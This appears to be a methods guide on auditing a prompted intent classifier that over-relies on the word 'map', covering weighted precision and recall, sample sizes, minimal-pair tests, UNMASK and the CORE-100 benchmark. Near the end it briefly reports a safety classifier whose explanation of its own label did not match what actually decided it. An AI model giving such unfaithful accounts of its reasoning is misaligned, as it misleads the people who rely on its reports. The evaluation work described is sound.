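The extra 100 queries containing "map" show more of the false positives. Suppose the model labels all 100 "map request" and is right about 60. Adding the 40 from the random sample gives 84 correct labels out of 140. Precision on queries with "map" is still 0.60, but the interval narrows from 0.45–0.74 to 0.52–0.68.

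Adding these queries to the others without weights would distort the overall scores. Queries with "map" now make up 140 of 300 labelled queries, or 47%, but only 20% of the log. Recall would appear to be 87/90, or 0.97, because the added queries contain no misses. The remedy is to give each query a weight equal to its group's share of the log divided by its share of the labelled set:

- with "map": 0.20 / (140/300) ≈ 0.43
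- without "map": 0.80 / (160/300) = 1.50

The team then adds up weights instead of counting queries.

| | TP | FP | FN |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "map" | 84 × 0.43 = 36.0 | 56 × 0.43 = 24.0 | 0 |
| Without "map" | 3 × 1.50 = 4.5 | 1 × 1.50 = 1.5 | 3 × 1.50 = 4.5 |
| Total | 40.5 | 25.5 | 4.5 |

Precision is 40.5/66, or 0.61, and recall is 40.5/45, or 0.90, as in the random sample. *Detecting Discussions of Technical Debt* (2022) weighted precision and recall this way for a deliberately unbalanced test sample.

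Weighting a sample to match the whole collection can change an estimate a lot. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in "skills", which are add-on packages for AI agents. Skills with scripts made up 40% of its sample but only 11.5% of the whole collection, so the paper gave each one a weight of 0.29. Together with weights for where the skills came from, this weighting lowered the estimated share of skills with flaws from 38.7% to 27.3%.

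Dividing the queries by a cue word doesn't bias the result, even if the word turns out to be a poor guide to the errors. As *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains, people still decide every label, so a poor division only makes the estimate less precise. A good one makes it more precise. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives the variance of overall accuracy as

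Σ Wₖ² Vₖ

where Wₖ is a group's share of the log and Vₖ is the variance of the accuracy measured in that group. In the example, the model is right about whether a query is a map request for 60% of queries with "map" and 97.5% of the others, or 90% overall. The standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for a random sample of 300.

Weighted estimates are less precise when a few queries carry much of the total weight. One more missed map request among the 160 queries without "map" would lower the estimated recall from 0.90 to 0.87. *Lumen-bench* (2026) had a person check 83 responses that a model had sorted by whether they were harmful, then weighted the results to represent 16,822 responses. The model classed 95% as harmful, while the weighted estimate was 83%. But the interval around that estimate ran from 69% to 93%, because rare disagreements between the person and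 the model received large weights.

Weighting also can't repair unreliable labels. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two people judged whether chatbot conversations had completed the user's task. A model's labels agreed with one person's 52% of the time and with the other's 39%. Weighting by how often the model used each label raised these figures to 72% and 81%. But the two people agreed with each other on only 62% of the sample (kappa 0.25), so it is unclear what agreement with either of them means.

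### What a small set cannot settle

Two hundred queries are enough to establish the main pattern in the example. If the three misses had been distributed at random among the 30 map requests, all three would have been among the six without "map" only about once in 200 tries. The set is too small to establish whether precision differs between queries with and without the word, since the precision for queries without it is based on only four labels. It is also too small to show that a revised prompt has raised precision from 0.61 to 0.68 if the team tests the new prompt on a fresh sample of the same size. Running both prompts on the same queries is more informative, because queries that are hard for either prompt then affect both scores.

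A team needs about four times as many cases to halve the width of an interval. Anglin calculates that measuring a recall of 0.90 to within 0.10 either way takes 40 true map requests, and measuring it to within 0.05 takes 145. When map requests make up 15% of traffic, finding that many means labelling about 270 or 970 random queries. Precision takes less labelling because the team can label only the queries that the model called map requests. About 360 of those are enough to measure a precision near 0.61 to within 0.05.

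Recall on queries without the cue word takes by far the most labels to measure. Only six of the 160 queries without "map" were map requests, so measuring a recall near 0.50 to within 0.10 would take about 2,500 labelled queries without "map". The extra sample of queries containing "map" doesn't help with this estimate.

The team can label fewer queries by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, for example among queries that begin with "where". *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated a version of this for finding paragraphs about wages. It sorted the paragraphs into ten groups by the model's estimated probability that they were about wages and drew 60 from each, so the sample included more likely wage paragraphs than ordinary random sampling would. The standard deviation of the recall estimate fell from 0.034 with random sampling to 0.014, and that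 of the precision estimate fell from 0.045 to 0.036. The team still needs to check some random queries from every group, because a model that over-weights "map" may give a very low probability to a map request that doesn't contain the word.

Liu and colleagues used 150 texts, 15 from each of eight main datasets and 10 from each of three others. Six annotators labelled 50 texts each, so every text had two sets of labels. Because a text could have up to three intents, the researchers measured agreement with the Jaccard score, the number of labels two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. For intent, the average score between the model and the annotators was 0.74, with bootstrap intervals of 0.70 to 0.81 for one set of annotators and 0.67 to 0.79 for the other. Kappa between the annotators was about 0.66.

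The researchers consider 150 texts sufficient because the intervals are fairly narrow. That is reasonable for overall agreement but not for single intents, because the eight broad intent categories average fewer than 20 texts each. Even across groups of 50 texts, individual annotators' agreement with the model on intent ranged from 0.69 to 0.86. Some texts also came with the intent already filled in, which would have inflated agreement if those texts counted towards the score.

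### Scores for several labels

The 17 false positives for "map request" are also misses for other labels. The next table shows all four labels for the random sample. Each row is a correct label, and each column is a label the model assigned.

| Correct label | Map request | Data request | Explanation | Other | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map request (30) | 27 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Data request (50) | 3 | 44 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
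| Explanation (40) | 5 | 2 | 31 | 2 | 0.78 |
| Other (80) | 9 | 2 | 3 | 66 | 0.83 |
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | |

"Explanation" has the lowest recall, at 0.78. The model missed nine "explanation" queries and labelled five of them "map request". If it had labelled those five correctly, recall would have been 0.90 without any change to the definition of "explanation".

Macro-averaging gives each label equal weight and produces a precision of 0.83, a recall of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.83 here. Micro-averaging adds up the counts for all labels first, so each query has equal weight. When every query has exactly one correct label and the model returns exactly one, each error adds one false positive and one false negative, so micro-averaged precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy, which here is 168/200, or 0.84. All of these averages are above 0.8, even though two in five "map request"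 labels are wrong.

In Lambros and Wilson's audit, precision was 93% for incidents labelled as prompt injection but 13% for those labelled as weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations that AI systems use to search text. Lambros and Wilson attribute most of the variation between labels to how clearly the definitions separate neighbouring categories, so low precision for one label is not in itself a sign of over-weighting.

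Some of the audit's figures rest on very few checks. One category has an estimated precision of 33%, with a 90% interval from 3% to 78%, because the reviewers checked only one of its labels, which was wrong. The method starts by treating every precision as equally likely, which gives an estimate of 50%, and the one wrong label lowers it to 33%. All 323 direct checks of precision came from technical security reports, and none came from the news stories about AI harms that the classifier also handled. A hand-labelled set has to include every kind of text on which the team intends to use the classifier.

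### Rare labels

Precision also depends on how common a label is. If π is the share of queries that truly belong to the label, r is recall, and f is the share of all other queries that wrongly get the label, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

In the example, r is 0.90 and f is 17/170, or 0.10. The table keeps both fixed and changes only the share of map requests.

| Share of map requests | Precision |
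|---|---|
| 30% | 0.79 |
| 25% | 0.75 |
| 15% | 0.61 |
| 5% | 0.32 |
| 1% | 0.08 |

As map requests become rarer, precision on them falls, because there are fewer to find and more other queries to mislabel as map requests. A classifier with a precision of 0.61 in real use would therefore score 0.75 on a test set with equal numbers of all four labels.

In practice f is unlikely to stay fixed. The model in the example mislabels every other query that contains "map" but fewer than 1% of those that don't. If a new group of users started asking the assistant to "map out" essays and holidays, precision would fall even if the share of map requests stayed the same.

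Low precision also makes a rare intent look more common than it is. The true number of queries with an intent is the number given that label, multiplied by precision and divided by recall. For map requests, 44 × 0.61 / 0.90 gives the correct total of 30.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.78 for "Expressing", so if the model gave that label to 20% of conversations, the true share would be about 9%. This estimate is rough because it relies on one person's labels for 194 conversations, but the researchers also treat the model's count as an upper bound. They explain that many conversations combined a personal disclosure with a practical request, and that the model often chose "Expressing" where the human chose "Asking" or "Doing".

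## Testing whether the word causes the error

In the invented hand-labelled sample, 16 of the 17 false positives for "map request" contain the word "map". The word is the most likely cause, but it could be common among the errors without causing them. For example, the query "why does Greenland look so big on this map" also contains a place name and asks how something looks on a map. If the model reacted to either of those, adding a warning about "map" to the prompt would address the wrong cause.

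Some tests need only the labels the team already has. These take little effort and help the team decide which words to study further. To find out how a word affects the classification, though, the team has to change the query and run the classifier again.

### Keyword-only baselines

A keyword-only baseline predicts labels from individual words alone. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, built such baselines for datasets of true and false claims. For each dataset, they trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to predict the label from the 40 most frequent words, excluding words like "the". They flagged 12 datasets on which it did far better than random guessing. In one of these, TruthSeeker2023, tweets containing "vaccines" or "pfizer" were consistently labeled "false", and those containing "marijuana"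 or "wealth" were always labeled "true".

An auditor can test a classifier by comparing a keyword baseline's labels with both the correct labels and the classifier's. In the invented sample of 200 queries, the keyword rule for "map" disagrees with the model on only four queries, but with the hand labels on 22.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) explain in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that even a strong baseline doesn't prove that a model uses the same shortcut. They trained models on only the second sentence of each pair in MNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference. The best of them reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label. The second sentence alone therefore contains many clues to the label, but a model trained on both sentences may not rely on them.

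### Error rates with and without the word

The next step is to set aside the true map requests and compare how often the model labels the remaining queries "map request" with and without the word "map". In the sample, it gives that label to all 16 of the remaining queries that contain "map" and to 1 of the 154 that don't. The true map requests have to be left out because "map" is legitimate evidence of a map request, so across all queries even a perfect classifier would return that label more often when the word is present.

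*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* gives this comparison a theoretical basis. It covers cases where the label causes the text, as a user's intent causes the query. If a predictor ignores an irrelevant feature Z, its predictions f(X) must be independent of Z among texts with the same correct label Y:

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

A classifier can pass this test and still over-weight the word, because the test compares averages, and the word might push some queries towards the label and others away from it. A classifier can also fail without over-weighting the word, because the theorem assumes that once the intent is fixed, nothing else in the query is correlated with the word. Real queries rarely meet that condition. For example, queries containing "map" probably name more places than other queries do, even when the user doesn't want a map.

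Teams also look for shortcuts by testing a classifier on data from a new source (an out-of-distribution test). Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked how well this works for question answering. They ranked popular models trained on the SQuAD dataset by their accuracy on each of five other datasets, and again by how much accuracy they lost on questions that five known shortcuts couldn't solve. The correlation between the two rankings was above 0.8 for TriviaQA, but 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. Accuracy on ordinary SQuAD test questions had a correlation of 0.70, higher than either of the last two.

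Question-answering datasets share shortcuts, so testing a model on a new dataset may not reveal that it relies on them. A model trained on TriviaQA lost about 15% of its accuracy when the shortcuts stopped working, compared with about 3% for one trained on SQuAD. For the geographic assistant, queries from a new customer would reveal over-weighting of "map" only if those users often used the word when they wanted something other than a map.

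### Masking the word

Deleting a word and checking whether the label changes is an unreliable test of whether the word caused the error. Deleting "map" from "map out my week" leaves "out my week", which nobody would type, so the label could change because the word is missing or because the text is strange. Elazar and colleagues reject deletion as a test for this reason.

The result also depends on what replaces the removed words. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 m away. Driving is correct because the car has to be there, but the short distance suggests walking. They replaced the phrase giving either the distance or the goal of washing the car, and compared how far each change moved the model's preference. For Qwen3-8B, the distance had about 10 times the effect of the goal when the replacement was a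 blank, 8 times when it was a vaguer phrase and 38 times when it was a phrase that implied the opposite. For GPT-OSS-20B, the ratios were 1.3, 2.2 and 14.7. Li and colleagues therefore treat the ratios as a rough guide and base their conclusions on other experiments.

Replacing part of the input with real text avoids the gaps. In their counterfactual attentiveness test, Elazar and colleagues swapped one of the two sentences for one from a randomly chosen example. Two random sentences are usually unrelated, so the correct label becomes "neutral". The test counts how often the model's label changes after the swap, using only cases where its first label wasn't "neutral". A model that keeps its answer has probably been ignoring the sentence that changed.

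Fine-tuned models changed their answer in 97% to 100% of cases on RTE, a small inference dataset, but in only 47% to 82% on MNLI. On reading comprehension, they changed it in more than 95% of cases, even though baselines that saw only part of the input scored very well. So the data can contain a shortcut that the model doesn't use. GPT-3's rate on MNLI fell from 93% with no demonstrations to 62% with three of each label, while its ordinary accuracy rose.

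The swap is automatic but crude. A model that only counts shared words would pass the test, since random sentences share few words. The assumed new label can also be wrong. Elazar and colleagues dropped SNLI after a hand check of 50 swapped pairs in which "neutral" was correct for only 70%. Many SNLI sentences describe a man, a woman or a child, so two unrelated sentences could be about the same person.

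### Minimal pairs and McNemar's test

The two queries in a minimal pair can have the same intent with the word replaced, or the same word with a different intent. The table shows both kinds of pair and a control.

| Edit | Original | Edited query | Label should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the word, keep the intent | map out my week (other) | plan my week (other) | stay the same |
| Replace the word, keep the intent | show me a map of the flood zones near Leeds (map request) | show me where the flood zones near Leeds are (map request) | stay the same |
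| Keep the word, change the intent | map my route to work (map request) | map my goals at work (other) | change |
| Control: replace a different word | map out my week (other) | map out my month (other) | stay the same |

The first row tests for false positives. The second tests for misses, so its edited query shouldn't contain another obvious cue. *Whether, Not Which* checked its emotion texts against lists of 20 to 25 words for each of six emotions, and a short list of map words would work here. The third row detects a classifier that passes the other tests by always returning the same label.

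Suppose the team tests a newer model that makes fewer mistakes than the one in the hand-labelled sample. The team takes 40 queries that contain "map" but aren't map requests, and replaces "map" in each without changing the intent. The model returns "map request" for 14 of the original queries and 2 of the edited ones.

| | Edited query: map request | Edited query: another label |
|---|---|---|
| Original: map request | 1 | 13 |
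| Original: another label | 1 | 25 |

McNemar's test uses only the 14 pairs in which the label switched to or from "map request". If the word had no effect, a switch in either direction would be equally likely, like heads or tails. Here 13 went one way and 1 the other. The exact p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven in 14 fair coin tosses:

p = 2 × (1 + 14) / 2¹⁴ = 30 / 16,384 ≈ 0.002

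Chance is therefore a poor explanation. The 26 unchanged pairs affect the size of the effect but not the p-value. Replacing the word lowered the share of "map request" labels from 35% to 5%, a drop of 30 percentage points. With 400 pairs and the same 14 switches, p would still be 0.002, but the drop would be only 3 points.

At least six pairs have to switch for the test to give a p-value below 0.05, even if they all switch the same way (five give 0.06). If the team expects one pair in ten to switch, it needs well over 60 pairs. The pairs should also come from different queries, because ten edits of "map out my week" are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

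The team should draw the original queries from all those that contain "map" but aren't map requests, including those the model labels correctly. If it selects only the errors, every switch will be away from "map request", and the test will give a low p-value even if the labels vary at random. Running the unedited queries a second time shows how much the labels vary without any edit. The control edits show how often any small change of wording switches the label.

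### How UNMASK finds and tests shortcuts

The pair test can be used only when someone already suspects that "map" is causing the error. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both the search for suspect words and the test. They applied their method mainly to BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models fine-tuned on MNLI.

First, GPT-4o read batches of training examples without their labels and proposed surface patterns that might act as shortcuts. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. One such line checks whether the second sentence contains "never", "no", "not" or a similar word. Code can check thousands of examples without the errors a language model might make. When a pattern combined several conditions, Qwen3-32B agreed with the code only 85% of the time.

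UNMASK next looked for patterns in the data that were associated with a label. Fisher's exact test takes a two-by-two table (pattern present or absent, label present or absent) and calculates how likely a table this uneven would be if the pattern and label were unrelated. The odds ratio measures the strength of the association. In the invented sample, the odds of a map request are 24 to 16 with "map" and 6 to 154 without it, so the odds ratio is about 38. UNMASK required an odds ratio of at least 1.5, adjusted the p-values for the number of patterns tested, and repeated the test on the 30% of examples it had held back. It selected ten of the 625 proposed patterns.

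A screening step then applied the comparison described above for "map" to each pattern. Among examples whose correct label was not the one associated with the pattern, it tested whether the model chose the associated label more often when the pattern was present. All ten patterns passed for both models.

Finally, GPT-4o edited examples to remove each pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B judged whether the label still applied. If either check failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. For each accepted pair, the researchers measured the change in the probability that the model gave to the suspected label:

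Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

A shortcut counted as confirmed if the probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gave p < 0.01. The table shows five of the ten patterns.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Mean Δp (points) | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | both models |
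| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | both models |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | both models |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | neither model |

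UNMASK confirmed nine patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, and three training runs gave the same result. The three patterns confirmed only on BERT had an effect of less than 3 points on RoBERTa. Both models learned from the same data, so an audit of the data alone would have missed this difference.

The last row is weak evidence for Ravuru and Srivastava's claim that a strong association in the data needn't lead to a shortcut in the model, though the claim is true in general. The estimated effect is almost as large as the one for negation, which passed the test with 421 pairs. With only 27 pairs, the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size, by the paper's own calculation. A team that tests a rare word on a couple of dozen queries and finds no effect may likewise have missed a real one.

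Sentiment classification gives better evidence. In each of two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, UNMASK found ten patterns that were strongly associated with a label, most of them lists of words like "superb" or "terrible". Thirteen of the 20 occurred often enough to test on BERT, and none was confirmed. The average change in probability was 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because sentiment words are what the task is about. The edits also had to preserve the sentiment, so any edit that removed "superb" would have had to replace it with another sign of approval. The result therefore shows that BERT did not depend on those particular words, and it comes from a single training run. Like "superb", "map" is real evidence for its label, so it too could have a high odds ratio without being over-weighted.

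If the confirmed patterns cause errors, training that counteracts them should improve accuracy. On HANS, a test set in which shared words often suggest the wrong label, the best such method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, the patterns included words for religions and ethnic groups. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a model's last layer, raised accuracy on the group of comments with the lowest accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. When the same method used the patterns that had failed the causal test, BERT's accuracy on IMDB barely changed, from 92.1% to 91.9%.

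### Testing a prompted model

UNMASK starts from labelled training data, which a team that only writes prompts doesn't have. Such a team has to find suspect words elsewhere, and the obvious places to look are the label names, the definitions, the demonstrations and the most common words in the misclassified queries from a hand-labelled set.

If the model's provider reveals probabilities, the team can measure a word's effect in log-odds, logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) defines the strength of a shortcut as the average difference in logit between two edited versions of each text that differ only in the shortcut. Under the paper's assumptions, this difference is the same for every text, but the difference in probability is not. For example, a fall from 0.50 to 0.20 and a fall from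 0.95 to 0.83 are both shifts of about 1.4 in log-odds, but the first is 30 percentage points and the second is 12.

If the model returns only a label, the team can run each query several times and use the share of runs that return "map request". Each query's share should count once, because the repeated runs are not extra pairs. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) describes a related check that uses several wordings of each intent. It splits the variation in a model's responses into a part from changes of intent and a part from changes of wording with the intent fixed. In a good classifier, almost all of the variation should come from the intent.

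To isolate the word's direct effect on the model, the rest of the prompt must stay the same for both queries in a pair. If software retrieves similar examples as demonstrations, "map out my week" and "plan my week" may retrieve different ones, so the demonstrations must be fixed. Leaving retrieval on measures the effect on the whole system, which is what users experience, and the difference between the two results shows how much retrieval contributes. The team can test other causes in the same way, for instance by repeating the pairs without the one demonstration that contains "map".

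### A conspicuous cue against an unstated fact

Li and colleagues tested prompted models on practical choices, such as the car wash question, rather than on intent labels. Their experiments are still the closest available template for carefully testing one conspicuous cue, which in their case was a short distance.

They varied the distance from 10 m to 100 km in 14 steps and measured how strongly seven open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) preferred walking:

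s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that the model prefers to walk. For comparison, they asked the same question about a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is near. A model that understood the constraint should prefer to drive to the car wash at every distance. None had such a flat curve. The preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both destinations, and the car wash mostly just lowered the scores:

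s(car wash, distance) ≈ s(coffee shop, distance) + δ

The average shift δ was between −2.0 and −10.1. The table shows the shortest distance at which four of the models preferred to drive.

| Model | Coffee shop | Car wash | Average shift δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10 km | 1 km | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 km | 2 km | −2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | never | 3 km | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 m | 10 m | −2.5 |

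GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to answer the original question correctly, but its shift was no larger than that of several models that failed. It was right because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 m away.

The two effects are only roughly additive. The curves had similar shapes, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97, but a high correlation doesn't show that the gap between the curves is constant. For Qwen3-8B, the gap was 8.8 at 10 m and 4.9 on average.

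Most commercial models don't provide the probabilities this method needs, so Li and colleagues also built CORE-100, a set of 100 minimal pairs. In the "active" version of each question, an unstated fact rules out the tempting choice. In the "removed" version, a small edit makes the tempting choice the right one. For example, one edit replaces a couch that someone has to move with a lamp. Five people judged each version. A pair qualified only if at least four of them agreed on the answer to each version and two auditors agreed that nothing else had changed. When the researchers audited 100 pairs from their earlier set of 500 questions, only four were similar enough in length and wording to meet the CORE-100 standard.

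The main score is selectivity:

S = p(A) − p(R)

Here p(A) is how often the model makes the cautious choice (such as driving) in the active version, where that choice is right, and p(R) is how often it does so in the removed version, where that choice is wrong. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always makes the cautious choice scores 0.

| Model | p(A) | p(R) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
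| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The human score is inflated because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep. All ten models wrongly applied the constraint when it didn't hold more often than they missed it when it did. Claude Opus 4.6 got every question right when the constraint was active, but came only fourth in selectivity. The models still often missed the constraint that an object has to be at the destination, as the car does at the car wash. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in only 47% of the active versions of those questions.

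Prompting helped very little. The researchers tried three instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, and to break the goal into steps. The only statistically reliable gain among the 12 combinations was 0.04, for DeepSeek R1 when told to break the goal into steps. Listing conditions raised GPT-5.4's score by 9 points on the older 500 questions but lowered its selectivity by 0.04 on CORE-100. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most conspicuous place or resource in the question was unavailable, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53 but hardly changed p(A), so a test on active questions alone would have missed the harm.

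Selectivity can also be measured for intents. Let p(A) be the share of true map requests containing "map" that get the label "map request", and p(R) the share that still get it after an edit that keeps the word but changes the intent. The model in the hand-labelled sample gave this label to every query with "map", so both shares would presumably be near 1 and S near 0, despite the model's perfect recall on true map requests containing the word. A team could also adapt the distance sweep by replacing "map" with weaker cues, first "chart" and then "plan", and checking whether the share of "map request" labels falls with each replacement while the intent stays the same.

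The scores don't transfer to intent classification. The car wash question requires an unstated fact, whereas "map out my week" includes the thing to be mapped. Classifying intent may therefore be easier than the task these models were given.

### When a pair gives the wrong answer

An edit can change the intent without anyone noticing. A person who checked 100 of UNMASK's accepted edits found that the correct label had changed in six. In some of these, the meaning had only softened, as when "never" became "rarely". In intent classification, changing "map" to "list" in a request for bus stops would change what the user wants, so the classifier's label should change too.

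Two people who haven't seen the classifier's labels are a safer choice for checking the pairs than a language model, which may make the same mistakes as the model under test. Checking 40 pairs won't take them long. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) studied pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that people had also judged, and found that validation by language models made the tests easier for language models.

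Extra information can also make a grader less accurate. In one of Li and colleagues' checks, GPT-5.4 was given a description of the constraint from the active version before it graded answers to the removed questions, and it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes.

Even careful edits can sound odd. Raters scored the naturalness of the unedited questions in CORE-100 at about 4 out of 5, and that of the versions with text removed between 3.3 and 3.6. If one side of a pair is consistently clumsier, the classifier may be reacting to the clumsiness rather than to the tested word. Matton and colleagues warn of a similar imbalance when one version needs only a small substitution and the other needs a longer, less fluent rewrite.

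The replacement word can also be a cue. If "plan" strongly suggests "other", replacing "map" with "plan" removes one cue and adds another, and the measured effect is the sum of both. Trying several replacements, such as "plan", "sketch" and "work out", shows whether the result depends on one of them. UNMASK has a related problem. Its edits often removed several patterns at once, so its figures are upper limits for each pattern. On CivilComments, the interjection pattern passed when the edits also removed other patterns, but on BERT it did not pass when it was the only one removed.

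Asking the model which word decided the label is quicker than these tests, but the answer is weak evidence because a model's explanation need not match what determined the label, as the safety classifier in *Paved with True Intents* showed. The answer is more useful for choosing which words to test. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) had a language model name the key words in a text, then replaced those words and counted how often the decision changed. The model that made the replacements occasionally changed other words too, despite instructions not to, so a program should check the two versions of each text for extra changes before anyone counts the results.

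## Reducing the error without retraining the model

Once tests have confirmed that a word causes errors, the team can change the prompt or what the system does with the model's answer. Most of these changes are quick to make, but any of them can replace one kind of error with another. The table shows two hypothetical revised prompts applied to the invented sample of 200 queries used earlier.

| Prompt | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
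|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 | 17 | 3 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| With a warning not to trust the word "map" | 18 | 5 | 12 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| With rewritten definitions | 27 | 8 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The warning removes 12 false positives but adds nine misses. A team that counted only false positives would keep it. The same problem can occur with real models. One of the instructions that Li and colleagues tried on the car wash questions worsened results almost entirely on the versions where the constraint no longer applied. Every change below therefore needs separate scores for false positives and misses, including misses among queries that lack the word.

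### Labels and definitions

Renaming a label takes almost no work. The label "map request" shares a word with the queries that are misclassified, so it could be renamed "show location", which describes the action the user wants. A line of code can translate the new name back to the old one for the rest of the system.

Replacing names with meaningless codes probably discards useful information. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested three pairs of names on GPT-J, an early open model, in a task of detecting hateful tweets. The model scored higher with "X" and "Y", or with "favor" and "against", than with "neutral" and "hate". But after the researchers corrected for the model's bias towards "hate", by a method explained below, "neutral" and "hate" gave the best results. An informative name both biases the model and helps it, so a name that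 describes the action looks like a reasonable compromise.

A definition should state what the user wants to receive. A definition built on what the query mentions, like those in the ReSearch prompt, can cause the error by itself. The following prompts for the geographic assistant are an illustration, and nobody has tested them. The first version might read:

> Classify the query as "map request", "data request", "explanation" or "other".
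> Map request: the query asks for a map or mentions a place.
> Data request: the query mentions data, a dataset or a file.
> Explanation: the query asks for an explanation.
> Other: anything else.

A revised version might read:

> Decide what the user wants to receive, then return one label.
> SHOW LOCATION: the user wants to see where something on Earth is, whether or not they say "map". Exclude questions about how maps work.
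> GET RECORDS: the user wants records or a file to use. Exclude questions about what data this assistant holds.
> EXPLAIN: the user wants an answer in words, including answers about maps, data or this assistant.
> OTHER: anything else, including planning ("map out my week") and computer settings ("map a network drive").

The exclusions are the part of the prompt most likely to fail, since Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B often did not follow such rules in Halterman and Keith's tests. The revised prompt therefore gives the correct label for the excluded queries. Renaming a label can also introduce new cue words. For example, "Find the location of the error in my spreadsheet" now shares a word with the label SHOW LOCATION.

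Better descriptions may bring only a small gain. In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026) had Qwen3-32B sort products from an online shop into 351 categories. Describing each category's distinguishing features raised the average F1 across categories from 74.2 to 74.8. Two programs that search for a better prompt, MIPROv2 and GEPA, scored 62.4 and 58.0 on the same categories, below the 65.5 of a plain prompt that listed every label. Those categories overlap far more than four intents do, so rewording a poor intent prompt may help more.

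### Demonstrations

The demonstrations should show "map" under another label as well as under "map request", and they should also show the intent without the word.

| | Map request | Another label |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "map" | show me a map of bus stops in York | map out my week |
| Lacks "map" | where are the flood zones near Leeds | plan my week |

The word "map" doesn't help predict the label in these four demonstrations, so a model might learn to disregard it and start to miss short map requests such as "map Leeds". Queries used as demonstrations can't also serve as test queries.

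The labels and their order need balancing as well. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) describes models' known tendencies to favour the most frequent label among the demonstrations and the label that comes last. Using equal numbers of demonstrations per label and shuffling their order addresses both. If software retrieves the demonstrations, limiting how many can share a label prevents it from selecting eight map requests for "map out my week". The collection it searches must also contain some counterexamples.

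There is little direct evidence that counterexamples help models classify intent. In the closest test, *Prompting for the Unknown* (Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt, 2026) gave four open models banking and assistant queries, some of which belonged to none of the listed intents. Adding five randomly chosen examples of such queries, labelled "unknown", to an ordinary classification prompt improved the detection of unknown intents only marginally. A counterexample chosen because it shares the over-weighted word may help more.

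Adding demonstrations of any kind has mixed effects. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations raised F1 from 57.1 to 57.8 on legal texts but lowered it from 56.6 to 55.0 on academic papers. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) tested ten models on 279 tasks. They measured how unevenly accuracy was spread across labels by dividing the standard deviation of the labels' accuracies by overall accuracy. The Llama-2 models scored 0.6 or more with two demonstrations or none. Eight demonstrations lowered this to about 0.4, and adding more made little difference.

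That measure doesn't detect over-weighting. The model in the invented sample would score 0.06, which looks excellent, although it mislabels every exception containing "map".

### Calibration

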